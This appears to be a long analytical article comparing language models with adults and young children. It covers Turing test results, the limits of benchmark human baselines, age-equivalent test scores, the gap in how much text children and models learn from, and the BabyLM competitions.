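| Test | Machine | Machine judged human | People judged human |
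|---|---|---|---|
| One partner | ELIZA | 22% | 67% |
| One partner | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| One partner, students | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% |
| Side by side | ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| Side by side | GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |
| Side by side | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| Side by side | Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 56% | 44% |
| Side by side | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% |

Turing test scores are a poor guide to ability. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, it was judged human more often than the actual people were. The persona doubled its score without adding to its knowledge of the world. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, a 1960s program that came within seven points of Turing's 30%. Bergen said that the models succeeded by making mistakes the way a person would, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

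The human baseline also varies. In the one-partner tests, participants took about three in ten real people for machines. There is little sign so far that the baseline depends on who the judges are. In a side-by-side study by Jones and Bergen with 284 participants, whose transcripts *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses, accuracy had no consistent relationship with age, knowledge of language models or how often someone used chatbots. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about their campus.

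Short conversations also favour the machine. Liu estimated the slowdown factor from a two-minute game with more than 1.5 million players. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that they were right in only 60% of games against bots. UC San Diego says that the models also passed a separate test with 15-minute conversations. A 15-minute conversation still contains much less text than the book-length works at the top of Epoch AI's range, although an interrogator who can ask questions should learn more from each word than a judge who only reads.

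Results in other languages and media are less complete. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided 3. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, judges who do slightly better than chance, and are right 55% of the time, could easily have produced the same result. In speech, machines were still easy to spot. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine.

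### Human scores on benchmarks

A benchmark's human baseline is the score that real people got on the same questions. In 2020, a researcher in language processing responded to Finnveden's forecast by arguing that this score is often only a noise ceiling, the point above which a test can't tell good performance from better. His main example was SuperGLUE, one of the test suites in Finnveden's data. Google's T5 model had already come close to SuperGLUE's human baseline after training on the tests' own examples, but nobody thought T5 was about to transform the economy.

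The problem starts when researchers collect answers by showing workers short passages without the context or consequences that would guide a decision at work. In one SuperGLUE task, people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and careful people often disagree because they read the sentences differently. The answer key records only one reading, so anyone who chose the other loses a point.

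A hypothetical test of 100 questions, 80 of them clear and 20 with two equally good answers, illustrates the effect on the score.

| | Clear questions right | Ambiguous questions right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Model A | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Model B | 80 | 14 | 94 |

Both models have learned which readings the workers who wrote the answer key tended to prefer, so they do better than chance on the ambiguous questions. This lets Model A match the human baseline even though it gets four questions wrong that no careful person would miss. Model B scores above the baseline because of the ambiguous questions, and it answers the clear ones no better than the person does.

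Models quickly passed baselines of this kind. *Beyond rating scales* describes SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE as two of the most common collections of language tests, and counts 20 models that had surpassed human performance by September 2022. It also describes the human baseline as non-expert. METR's human task times and the annotator disagreements in the 2025 translation competition showed that newer baselines have similar problems.

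The researcher recommended tests that look for mistakes directly. One kind changes a question slightly so that the right answer changes, and checks whether the model's answer changes too. In another, people search for questions that humans agree on and the model gets wrong. Models did much worse on both. ANLI came from a search like this, but one aimed at earlier models. A new search aimed at GPT-3 might have eliminated even the small improvement that Finnveden saw.

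Finnveden didn't think forecasters should wait for machines to beat people on every question anyone could think of, though he agreed that this would be much harder than matching people's average score. People and machines work so differently, he argued, that each will be better at some things for no deep reason, so by the time machines are better at everything, they will be far better at most things. In chess, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but teams of people and computers went on beating computers alone. He estimated that requiring computers to be better in every situation would have put the date they overtook people at least 20 years too late. He also guessed that 90% on most benchmarks corresponds to at least 99% in ordinary use, because benchmark makers pick difficult and ambiguous questions.

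He is right that "better at most things" is the more useful threshold, but the SuperGLUE baseline is still a poor measure of it. Showing that a model is better than people at most things requires tests that can still measure a difference at that level. On a test with a noise ceiling, a model that matches people may only be matching their disagreements. The researcher also doubted that benchmark accuracy carries over to work. People become reliable in a job partly because they know its rules and the consequences of mistakes, which a worker labelling sentence pairs doesn't know.

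## Whether models already use language as well as a young child

Because adult human level is hard to define, some writers compare models with children. Child-level performance means doing as well as a child of a stated age on language tasks, however the model acquired the ability. Much of what young children say is about things they can see and touch, and a text-only model can't see or touch anything, so this may not be as easy a standard as it looks.

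### What a three- to five-year-old can do

Young children can't reliably say whether a sentence is grammatical, and laboratory tasks often underestimate their abilities. In the wug test, a researcher shows a child a made-up creature called a wug and asks what two of them are called. English-speaking children learn the plural rule by age two but don't reliably pass this test until their first year of school. Researchers therefore rely mainly on recordings of everyday talk, as *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) explains.

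The recordings show that two-year-olds use "the" and "a" almost without error, but other parts of grammar take longer. English-speaking children for years say things like "He eat cookies", and a three-year-old may still say "drinked" and "catched". Several studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) put adult-like processing of syntax at about age five. Children's sentences keep getting more complex after that, and eight-year-olds use far more subordinate clauses than three-year-olds.

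Young children also keep track of what the other person has said and can see. When one mother asked her child, "Have you ever had an itch?", the child answered, "That's the itch over there." The switch from "an" to "the" is right because the child has a particular itch in mind. By three, children interpret the difference between "a" and "the" correctly about 85% of the time. Before they are six, they begin to reason aloud with "why", "because" and "if", and to follow stories about what someone else believes.

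| Part of language | What a young child does | What text alone can test |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Finds the picture that matches a word | Whether a model can define words and relate them to each other |
| Grammar | Speaks in whole sentences, with slips such as "drinked" | Nearly everything except pronunciation and intonation |
| Reference | Talks about things that both people can see | Reference to things the text has mentioned |
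| Conversation | Takes up the other person's topic | The wording of a reply, but not its timing, tone or gestures |
| Inference | Works out from pictures and talk what someone wants or believes | The same stories in writing, which is a different task |

### Giving a model an age

In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. These comparisons cover mathematics and programming as well as language.

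He based his forecast on growth in compute. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 10 to 100. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, so he expected another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler. That jump would bring models to the level of experts with doctorates by the end of 2027.

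The ages don't enter this arithmetic, but readers use them to judge how large the next jump will be, and they are a poor scale for that. If GPT-2 matched a four-year-old and GPT-4 a seventeen-year-old, another jump of thirteen years would give a model that matches a thirty-year-old, and people of thirty don't speak much better than people of seventeen. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by switching from ages to qualifications at the top of the scale, but then nothing shows that the two jumps are the same size.

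Aschenbrenner himself called the comparison with people "difficult and flawed". He also said GPT-4 was uneven, but he thought developers could remove the limits that caused most of its weaknesses. A critique on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls the high-schooler label the argument's first "leap of faith", because the rest of the forecast starts from it.

The preschooler label is just as doubtful. It is based on what impressed people about GPT-2 in 2019, such as a story about unicorns and a paragraph about the American Civil War that was the best of ten attempts. GPT-2 could also "barely count to 5". The label therefore averages writing ability far above a preschooler's with counting ability below that of many preschoolers.

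A model can also sound like a small child without being at a child's level. Strange Loop Canon's *Toddler vs AI* trained a version of GPT-2 on nursery rhymes, stories and encyclopedia articles about animals, the favourite subjects of the author's three-year-old son, then mixed the model's sentences with the boy's. The boy said "Jingle all the warthog", and the model wrote "happy happy shepherds". Their sentences are hard to tell apart, partly because the author chose training text to produce this kind of sentence. The boy had also learned about dinosaurs from toys, a video, a museum and long conversations, whereas the model had only the text.

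A series of ages can support a forecast only if a single age describes each model and models acquire abilities in roughly the same order as children. Otherwise, we can't infer from the label "preschooler" what a model can do beyond the tasks used to assign that label.

### One model, several ages

Speech-language pathologists use tests that express language skill as an age. For *HumBEL* (Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani, 2024), a licensed clinician evaluated two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on parts of CELF-5, a clinical test for people aged 5 to 21. The older model, InstructGPT, received the instructions in up to three wordings, so some of its results are ranges.

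| Task | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the two words that go together best, stopping after four errors in a row | 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months | 14 years 7 months |
| The same task without stopping | 7 years 5 months to 8 years 10 months | 14 years 7 months |
| Make a sentence from given words | 12 years 7 months to over 21 | not tested |
| Repeat a sentence | over 21 | not tested |
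| Use language socially | under 3 | under 3 |

These ages range from below three to above twenty-one in a single model, which Sicilia and colleagues call atypical of people. ChatGPT's age for word choice was more than five years higher than InstructGPT's, but its age for social language was still under three. A forecaster would predict adult ability within a release or two by extending the trend in word choice, but no progress by extending the trend in social language.

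The highest and lowest ages are less informative than they seem. Repeating a sentence tests a child's short-term memory, but a model has the sentence in its input. The social score counts non-verbal cues and taking the initiative, which a text model cannot show. Without those items, InstructGPT showed 48% of the skills and ChatGPT 60%, but the test has no age norms for this shortened version. The answer key is also debatable. In an example adapted from the test, the clinician marked InstructGPT wrong for pairing "car" with "boat" instead of "boat" with "water", although cars and boats are both means of transport.

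A single age summarizes a child's abilities fairly well because they develop together. *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories* (Shah and Varma, 2025), a review of comparisons between models and people, found that researchers had hardly studied how models' scores on different cognitive tests correlate. Models' scores on ordinary benchmarks do tend to rise together, which is why Epoch AI can combine them into an index. But two abilities can rise together while one remains at a toddler's level and the other at an adult's.

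### The order in which abilities arrive

The word-choice test starts with easy words and ends after four errors in a row, because it assumes that someone who misses the easy words will also miss the hard ones. With one wording of the instructions, InstructGPT scored 3% under this rule and 50% without it. The clinician saw it miss relations as easy as "shirt" and "jacket" but correctly identify others as hard as "copious" and "teem". It had learned some later words without the earlier ones, so the rule lowered its age-equivalent score by more than four years.

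*From Babbling to Fluency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether 15 models released between 2019 and 2024 followed the order in which children develop language abilities. It sorted language tasks into three stages. The first, for children up to six, included word meanings and simple reasoning with "because", "if" and "why". The second, for ages six to twelve, covered complex grammar, and the third, for over-twelves, covered ambiguous words and logical reading questions. If models developed as children do, a model that did well at one stage should also have done well at the earlier ones.

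The results didn't follow this pattern. Most models did at least as well on complex grammar as on the first-stage tasks. T5 and RoBERTa were half as accurate as other models on word meanings. Gemma 2 did well on many of the tasks but fell behind on a simple test of verbs and their objects. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model's training text explains its strengths better than the stages of child development do.

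However, no children took these tests. The items with "because", "if" and "why" come from a benchmark written for machines, and the word items come from vocabulary tests and a dictionary for learners of English. A question can be too hard for a five-year-old even if it involves a skill that five-year-olds have. Versions of T5 and Gemma 2 with further training also did very well on the tasks the originals had failed, so the test format may have caused some of the failures.

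Children don't all follow one order either. At about age two, children learning Italian or Mandarin use grammatical subjects as adults do, but children learning English take until about four. Shah and Varma warn that when a single model does seem to develop like a child during training, this may only reflect the order of its training text.

### Giving children and models the same test

A fair comparison gives children and models the same items, and Shah and Varma describe three steps where it can go wrong. Researchers first have to adapt the child's task to a form the model can process. Turning a picture book into a written story, for example, can make the task easier for the model and different from the one the child did. Researchers then need a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human behaviour. Finally, they have to choose a measure of how well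 the two match.

*DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of the first problem by testing vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It collected seven tasks with data from children, adults or both. In one, toddlers see two pictures and hear "Look at the dog!", and researchers measure how long the toddlers look at each picture. In another, older children choose which of four pictures matches a sentence such as "The brown horse chases the white dog", and one of the wrong pictures shows a brown dog chasing a white horse.

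The measure is how closely a model's answers resemble people's, including their mistakes. If people give a fraction $h_i$ of their answers to picture $i$, and the model gives it a probability $m_i$, the difference is

$$D = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{m_i},$$

which is zero when the two match exactly. If 70% of children choose the right picture and 30% choose the one with the animals swapped, a model that is always right is more accurate than the children but doesn't resemble them. The table compares one group of people with another group, with the closest model, and with a model that has had no training.

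| Task | Ages | Other people | Closest model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the named picture | 18–30 months | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Choose a picture for a word | 3–12 years and adults | 0.091 | 0.179 | 0.740 |
| Choose a picture for a sentence | 11–12 years | 0.028 | 0.576 | 0.908 |

The closest model resembled toddlers about as closely as toddlers resembled each other, but it differed greatly from the older children on sentences. On a harder task with adult data, in which two captions contain the same words in a different order, trained models resembled adults hardly more than the untrained model did. The untrained model also matched how infants group objects better than any trained model did, so resembling a child is not always a sign of ability.

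Those models were small, with at most about a billion parameters. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six tasks and compared them with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did relatively well on the two language tasks, which were choosing a picture to match a word and choosing one to match a sentence. They did poorly on visual pattern puzzles and scored close to chance at recognising rotated shapes.

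The children's scores also give better evidence about the order of abilities than Yang and colleagues' stages, because models and children answered the same questions. Within each task, items that were easy for children were only slightly more likely to be easy for models. Children were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. On sentences, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able, often younger, children, and the larger models matched the more able children.

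Small changes to a test can affect a model's score as much as a child's. In preliminary trials, one small model scored 72% on vocabulary with the basic instructions, 84% with the best instructions and 48% when it was told only to reason step by step. Tan and colleagues chose simple instructions that no model handled very badly. They note that the test items are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

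Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested 45 models on using "the" and "a" before nouns, which two-year-olds already do well. They took recordings of 12 English-speaking children aged two to three and found every place where a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun. Each model was given the conversation up to that point and assigned a probability to each word. The models then had to pass two tests.

One test was whether a model combined "the" and "a" freely with nouns or had only memorised phrases. Children use 25% of their nouns with both words, and even a speaker who combined them freely would use only about 24% with both. The share is low because many nouns occur only once or twice in the recordings, and most favour one of the two words, as "bathroom" favours "the".

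The other test measured how often a speaker switches between "a" and "the" when reusing a noun that the other person has just used. Adults talking to each other switch 21.5% of the time, and the children switched 22.6% of the time. Most of the models passed the first test, but only RoBERTa, which switched 23.9% of the time, and a model trained on 100 million words passed both. The models trained on about as much text as a young child hears switched far too often. A small version of GPT-2 narrowly failed both tests, switching 25.2% of the time on the second.

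So on this one skill, GPT-2 does only slightly worse than a preschooler. All 45 models had fewer than a billion parameters, because running even these took two weeks, so the result is weak evidence about current models. A model passed if its difference from people was small enough to be due to chance. The study had only 12 children, and a couple of percentage points separated RoBERTa, which passed, from GPT-2, which failed. The training data for some models probably included the recordings.

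### Whether models have reached a child's level

There is a strong case that models have passed young children in written language. Their vocabulary and grammar go well beyond a five-year-old's, and they can keep track of a long conversation. In the side-by-side Turing test, interrogators usually took GPT-4.5 for the human after five-minute typed conversations, a result no four-year-old could have achieved.

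Critics point to models' mistakes on simple items, such as InstructGPT's trouble with "shirt" and "jacket". Children make simple mistakes too, and a model shouldn't have to be flawless to count as their equal. But a child who says "drinked" is applying a rule too widely, so a parent can guess that "catched" will follow, whereas InstructGPT's successes on hard words didn't help anyone predict its failures on easy ones. This is a good reason not to infer one skill from another, but it's weak evidence about models in 2026, since InstructGPT and ChatGPT were early systems and ChatGPT already did much better on that task.

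Another objection is that models don't connect words to the world. According to *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), vision-language models often fail to tell a picture of a red ball on a blue cube from one of a blue ball on a red cube. In the pilot study for *BabyVision* (2026), even the best model tested, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, was about 20% behind six-year-olds on basic visual tasks such as tracking and telling shapes apart. *KidVis* (2026) also found a large gap between the 20 models it tested and children aged six and seven.

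Most of those visual tasks need little or no language, so failing them is mainly a failure of vision, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk. The confusion over the ball and the cube is more serious, because the words are simple and the model gets their relation wrong. Newer models did relatively well on the sentence task in *LEVANTE-bench*, which tests the same ability, so a general inability to connect sentences with pictures is unlikely. But choosing one of four still pictures covers little of what a child talks about, which includes moving objects, pointing fingers and things just out of sight.

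Models also learn mostly from adults' writing. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) notes that child language is only a small part of their training data. That matters to someone who wants a model to imitate a child, but a model can perform at a child's level without sounding like a child or having learned like one. The reliance on writing matters more for speech, where judges could still identify most of the dialogues that involved a machine.

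The case for models is weakest on the social use of language. ChatGPT showed 60% of the skills that the clinician could check in text, which is a poor result even with the unfair items excluded. Models have improved since then, and the Turing test results suggest that they now handle casual conversation well. But a Turing test interrogator is trying to spot a machine, and doesn't check, as a clinician would, whether it understands a hint or notices that someone is confused.

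## Whether models can learn language from what a child hears

A model that passed every language test for five-year-olds might still have learned in a way that no child could. Child-like learning means acquiring language from the same kind of input as a child gets, and about as much of it. It depends on data efficiency. One learner is more data-efficient than another if it needs less data to reach the same ability.

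### How much more a model reads

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much people talk around them. That adds up to between 6 and 60 million words by age five. By age twenty the range is about 30 to 200 million, and heavy reading could raise the upper figure to 400 million. Frank estimated that models trained on roughly a trillion tokens receive up to five orders of magnitude more language than children, and at least three orders of magnitude more than the most literate adults.

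Developers have since trained models on much more text. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is about 26 trillion words for Qwen3 and 210 billion for GPT-3. The last two columns show each model's total as a multiple of a person's.

| Person | Words heard or read | GPT-3 | Qwen3 |
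|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little talk | 6 million | 35,000 | 4.3 million |
| Age 5, much talk | 60 million | 3,500 | 430,000 |
| Age 20, little talk | 30 million | 7,000 | 870,000 |
| Age 20, much talk and reading | 400 million | 525 | 65,000 |

The conversion is rough for Qwen3, whose training text covers many languages and includes computer code, but the gap is now about five to six and a half orders of magnitude. It grew 120-fold in five years, so extrapolating from these two models leads further from human level.

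But these ratios compare how much text people and models have had, which may be far more than they needed. Qwen3 also learned chemistry and programming, which five-year-olds don't know. A fair comparison has to measure either how much data each learner needs to reach the same ability or what each learns from the same data.

The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough answer to the second question. With 100 million words, or 140 million tokens, its term for limited text is $410.7/(1.4\times10^{8})^{0.28}$, or about 2.15 nats. Even an infinitely large model would then have a loss of 3.84, while GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.00. Halving the 2.15 nats would take about twelve times as much text. DeepMind fitted the formula to models with far more training data, so it is weak evidence about what a different kind of learner could do with so few words.

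Frank made the point more bluntly in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, an August 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review* (Wilkins, 2026). He said that toddlers start producing sentences after about 10 to 30 million words, whereas training GPT-2 on 30 million produces "a nonsense generator."

### Where 92,000 years comes from

A more widely publicised figure is 92,000 years, the time a person would need to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. It appears in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), which announced a theory of language acquisition by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, and in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*.

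Neither announcement shows its calculation, but the following one fits. OpenAI's text collection for GPT-3 held about 500 billion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, the rate Frank used on his blog, Babies Learning Language, that is 375 billion words. A child who hears just over 4 million words a year would need 92,000 years to hear that many.

If that is the source, the figure is the time needed to hear a model's training text, and it depends on the model and the listener. GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion of those tokens. At 4 million words a year, a child would need 55,000 years to hear them, and more than 6 million years to hear Qwen3's text. Reading GPT-3's text aloud day and night would take 2,700 years. The child would need much longer because 4 million words a year is only about 75 minutes of continuous speech a day.

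The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT needed all of its text to learn language, although it learned facts and other skills from that text too. It counts only words and leaves out what a child sees, touches and does while hearing them, although Rowland and colleagues' theory is largely about those things.

### Four explanations of the gap

Frank's first explanation is that evolution prepared people's brains before they heard a word. Some psychologists think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events. A child who already expects a ball to still exist when it is out of sight has less to work out from "The ball is under the bed". Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist quoted in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, thinks people are "intelligent from the start" and build on that.

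The evidence from small models is mixed. When trained on as many words as a child hears, with no built-in grammar, they learn many constructions, including some that look identical on the surface. They do less well on sentences like "What did the boy say he ate?", where "what" stands for the missing object of "ate". They learn part of this pattern but often fail to extend it to new constructions. Perhaps they fail because they lack an innate bias that children have, but they also lack everything in a child's life besides the words, so we can't tell from the failure which is the cause.

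The second explanation is that children connect words to what they see and feel. This fits the order in which they learn words, with nouns coming more easily than verbs and concrete nouns more easily than abstract ones. But Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that blind children learn language largely without trouble. Sight therefore can't be essential, though touch and shared activity might partly substitute for it.

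Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University tested how much a model could learn from what one child saw and heard. A camera on the child's head recorded about 250,000 words of speech, only a few weeks' worth at 4 million words a year. The researchers gave a neural network still frames from the video and transcripts of what people were saying at the time. The network had to learn which words went with which sights, and it learned to recognise simple objects such as a ball. Vong told the *Washington Post* that the network had no built-in clues about language, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*.

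This is good evidence that a general-purpose learner can link some words to objects from very little natural input. It's weak evidence about the rest of language, since naming a ball requires no grammar. The network also received a written transcript, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

A larger test in 2026 was less encouraging. Researchers from Meta, Stanford and other institutions built the EgoBabyVLM Challenge from about a thousand hours of video recorded by cameras on young children's heads. According to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, leading vision-language models did worse on this footage than on the tidy images they usually get. Adding pictures is therefore not enough if the model can't use the kind a child sees.

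Rowland and colleagues favour a third explanation, active and social learning. The Brighter Side of News' *Children’s brains learn language in ways AI can’t imitate, study finds* lists four main ideas in their framework. Children are born ready to learn but without a complete language system. They build knowledge by watching, asking and experimenting. Their culture and the language around them shape what they learn. They also develop in stages. A child who points at a dog and hears "dog", for example, has chosen what to learn about and when.

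Adults speak to children in simpler language, and this part of the explanation is easy to test. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained models on either speech to children or Wikipedia, in English, French and German (*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*). Across two training methods and three sets of grammar tests, speech to children gave no consistent advantage. So simple wording alone probably doesn't explain much of the gap, at least for grammar.

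The rest is harder to test with recordings, because a model can't point at something in a recording and change what the adult says next. In a March 2026 paper, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a system that learns by both observing and acting, with a controller that decides when to do each. But according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, learning by action alone takes an enormous number of attempts, and the proposal depends on observation making those attempts more useful.

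Finally, some of the gap may come from unequal tests. Researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models only on material suitable for American elementary schools. Making the models larger or training them further on mathematics did little to improve their performance beyond that material. A general-purpose model therefore needs a lot of text just to cover subjects that children don't know.

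But Li and colleagues' elementary-school collection still contained 88 billion tokens, about a thousand times what a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard. They limited the subject matter to a child's level but didn't limit the amount of text to what a child hears, or try to find the smallest collection that would be enough. Frank also notes that adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having encountered far less language, so fairer tests would narrow the gap without closing it.

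### The BabyLM competitions

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, compares what language models learn from a limited number of words. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the "strict" track and up to 10 million in the "strict-small" track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases these limits on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. At that rate, a child hears 24 to 84 million words by age twelve, and 10 million corresponds to the first two to five years.

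Any text used to train helper programs also counted towards the limit. Without this rule, an entrant could have used a large model to write ideal training stories. Small models trained on such stories have been surprisingly competent, but the model that wrote them was trained on far more language than a child hears.

The amount of text was realistic for a child, but the kind of text was less so. In 2023, film subtitles made up 31% of the official collection and speech to children only 5%, because researchers had transcribed fewer than 10 million words of such speech. The organisers found more recordings the following year and raised its share to 29%, counting the children's own words.

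The main grammar test gives a model two sentences that differ slightly, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model scores a point if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Other tests cover dialogue, knowledge of the world and language understanding.

The 2023 winner used a masked model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. GPT-style models predict each word only from the words before it. The 2024 winner combined the two methods in one model. The 2025 winners included a diffusion model, which restores damaged text over several steps, and a model that learned partly through interaction.

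| Year | Main changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Official text collection; separate track allowing extra non-language data | Winners beat Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words |
| 2024 | Entrants may choose their own text; new track with images | Combined model won; no image-and-text entry beat the organisers' models |
| 2025 | New track with interaction | Some entries beat the best methods of earlier years |
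| 2026 | New track in English, Dutch and Chinese; no separate image or interaction tracks | Workshop in Budapest |

Many entrants tried to imitate a child's progress by presenting easy text before hard text, but this rarely helped in 2023. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the separate tracks for images and interaction ended partly because no image-and-text entry had beaten the organisers' models and no interaction entry had beaten those in the strict track. These results count against the simplest versions of the second and third explanations, though captioned photographs are a poor substitute for the real objects and people around a child.

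### How far BabyLM models are from people

The tests suited small models, so the victory over Llama 2 makes the gap look smaller than it is. Mueller and colleagues explain that none of the 2024 tests required a model to write anything. They also removed every question containing a word that was too rare in the training text. When they first tried the language-understanding tasks without extra training, their own small models often scored no better than chance, so they let entrants train their models further on each task.

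Children can learn a board game by being told the rules, and large models can likewise do many new tasks from instructions or a few examples. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text couldn't do this at all. The *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) includes evidence that models trained on fewer than 100 million tokens are worse than children at pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

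BabyLM has therefore shown that models can learn a lot of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but not that they can learn to talk from that many.

### Whether the yearly results form a trend

A forecaster could try to use BabyLM scores to estimate when better designs will make up for having less text. Suppose one design scores 75 after training on 10 million words and 80 after 100 million, and a better design the next year scores 82 after 100 million. Ten times as much text added 5 points, so the 2 points from the better design are equivalent to having $10^{2/5}$, or about 2.5, times as much text. GPT-3 had 2,100 times as much text as the strict track allows. If designs kept improving by the same factor each year, they would make up for that difference in just over eight years.

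This is the straight-line argument again, and it needs a yearly gain that can't be measured from the real competition. From 2024, entrants could choose their own training text, so better text may explain part of any improvement that year. The organisers also changed the tests. Their 2024 models used designs that had done well in 2023, which allows a comparison between those two years, but a single comparison isn't enough to establish a trend.

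Computing power is another problem. In 2023 entrants could train on the same 100 million words as often as they liked, and in 2024 the models with more training compute generally scored higher. The 2026 rules also limit the total number of words a model may read, counting repeats. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), an entrant's report, the limit is 1 billion words in the strict track and 100 million in strict-small, or ten full readings of the largest collection allowed. A model that scores lower under this limit than one trained without it could still be the better learner.

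The 2025 results are somewhat better evidence of progress. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025) reports that entries in the strict and interaction tracks beat the best earlier methods and that compute no longer fully explained the scores. But another version of the abstract reports only that entries in the strict-small and interaction tracks beat the organisers' models. Establishing whether there is a trend would require retraining each year's winner on the same text with the same compute, and giving them all the same tests.

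### Whether child-like learning is close

People who expect rapid progress can point to how little effort has gone into the problem. If that is the main reason it's hard, a modest effort could bring large gains. Frank wrote that data efficiency hadn't been a priority because the field had embraced scale. Wilcox (2025), one of BabyLM's organisers, says expensive training runs keep many researchers out and discourage the rest from taking risks, while small models let them try new ideas cheaply. Large developers may also take more interest if they run short of good text.

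Scientific American's report on the head-camera study said that the right type of data could also narrow the gap dramatically. In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), an entrant says that borrowing from how people acquire language has improved some models, and that combining vision and language may still work despite the early failures. These hopes are reasonable, but the competition's clearest gains so far have come from better model designs and training methods.

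The compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months up to 2023, but the text needed may not fall at the same rate, because saving compute can mean using more text. A smaller model could match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute, for example, but only by training on four times the text. Researchers would count this as algorithmic progress even though the model would be less data-efficient. If the text needed did halve every eight months, the 430,000-fold difference between what Qwen3 was trained on and what a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard would disappear in about twelve and a half years.

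The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that training may hardly have become more data-efficient in recent years. He thinks models improved mainly because developers added more and better data, including work by hundreds of paid experts for each skill. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reasoning training can attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. He also thinks open models can stay within a few months of the leading models because data is easier to copy than training methods. This is weak evidence at best, since rivals also copy published methods. But he is right that better models aren't in themselves evidence of more efficient learning.

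Forecasting is hard mainly because nobody knows how much each of the four explanations contributes. In August 2026 Frank was still calling children's language learning "totally miraculous". If children's advantage comes mostly from innate structure, a new model design might capture much of it, and someone could find that design next year or not for decades. If it comes mostly from talking and acting with other people, researchers may not be able to test the idea without machines that spend a long time with people.
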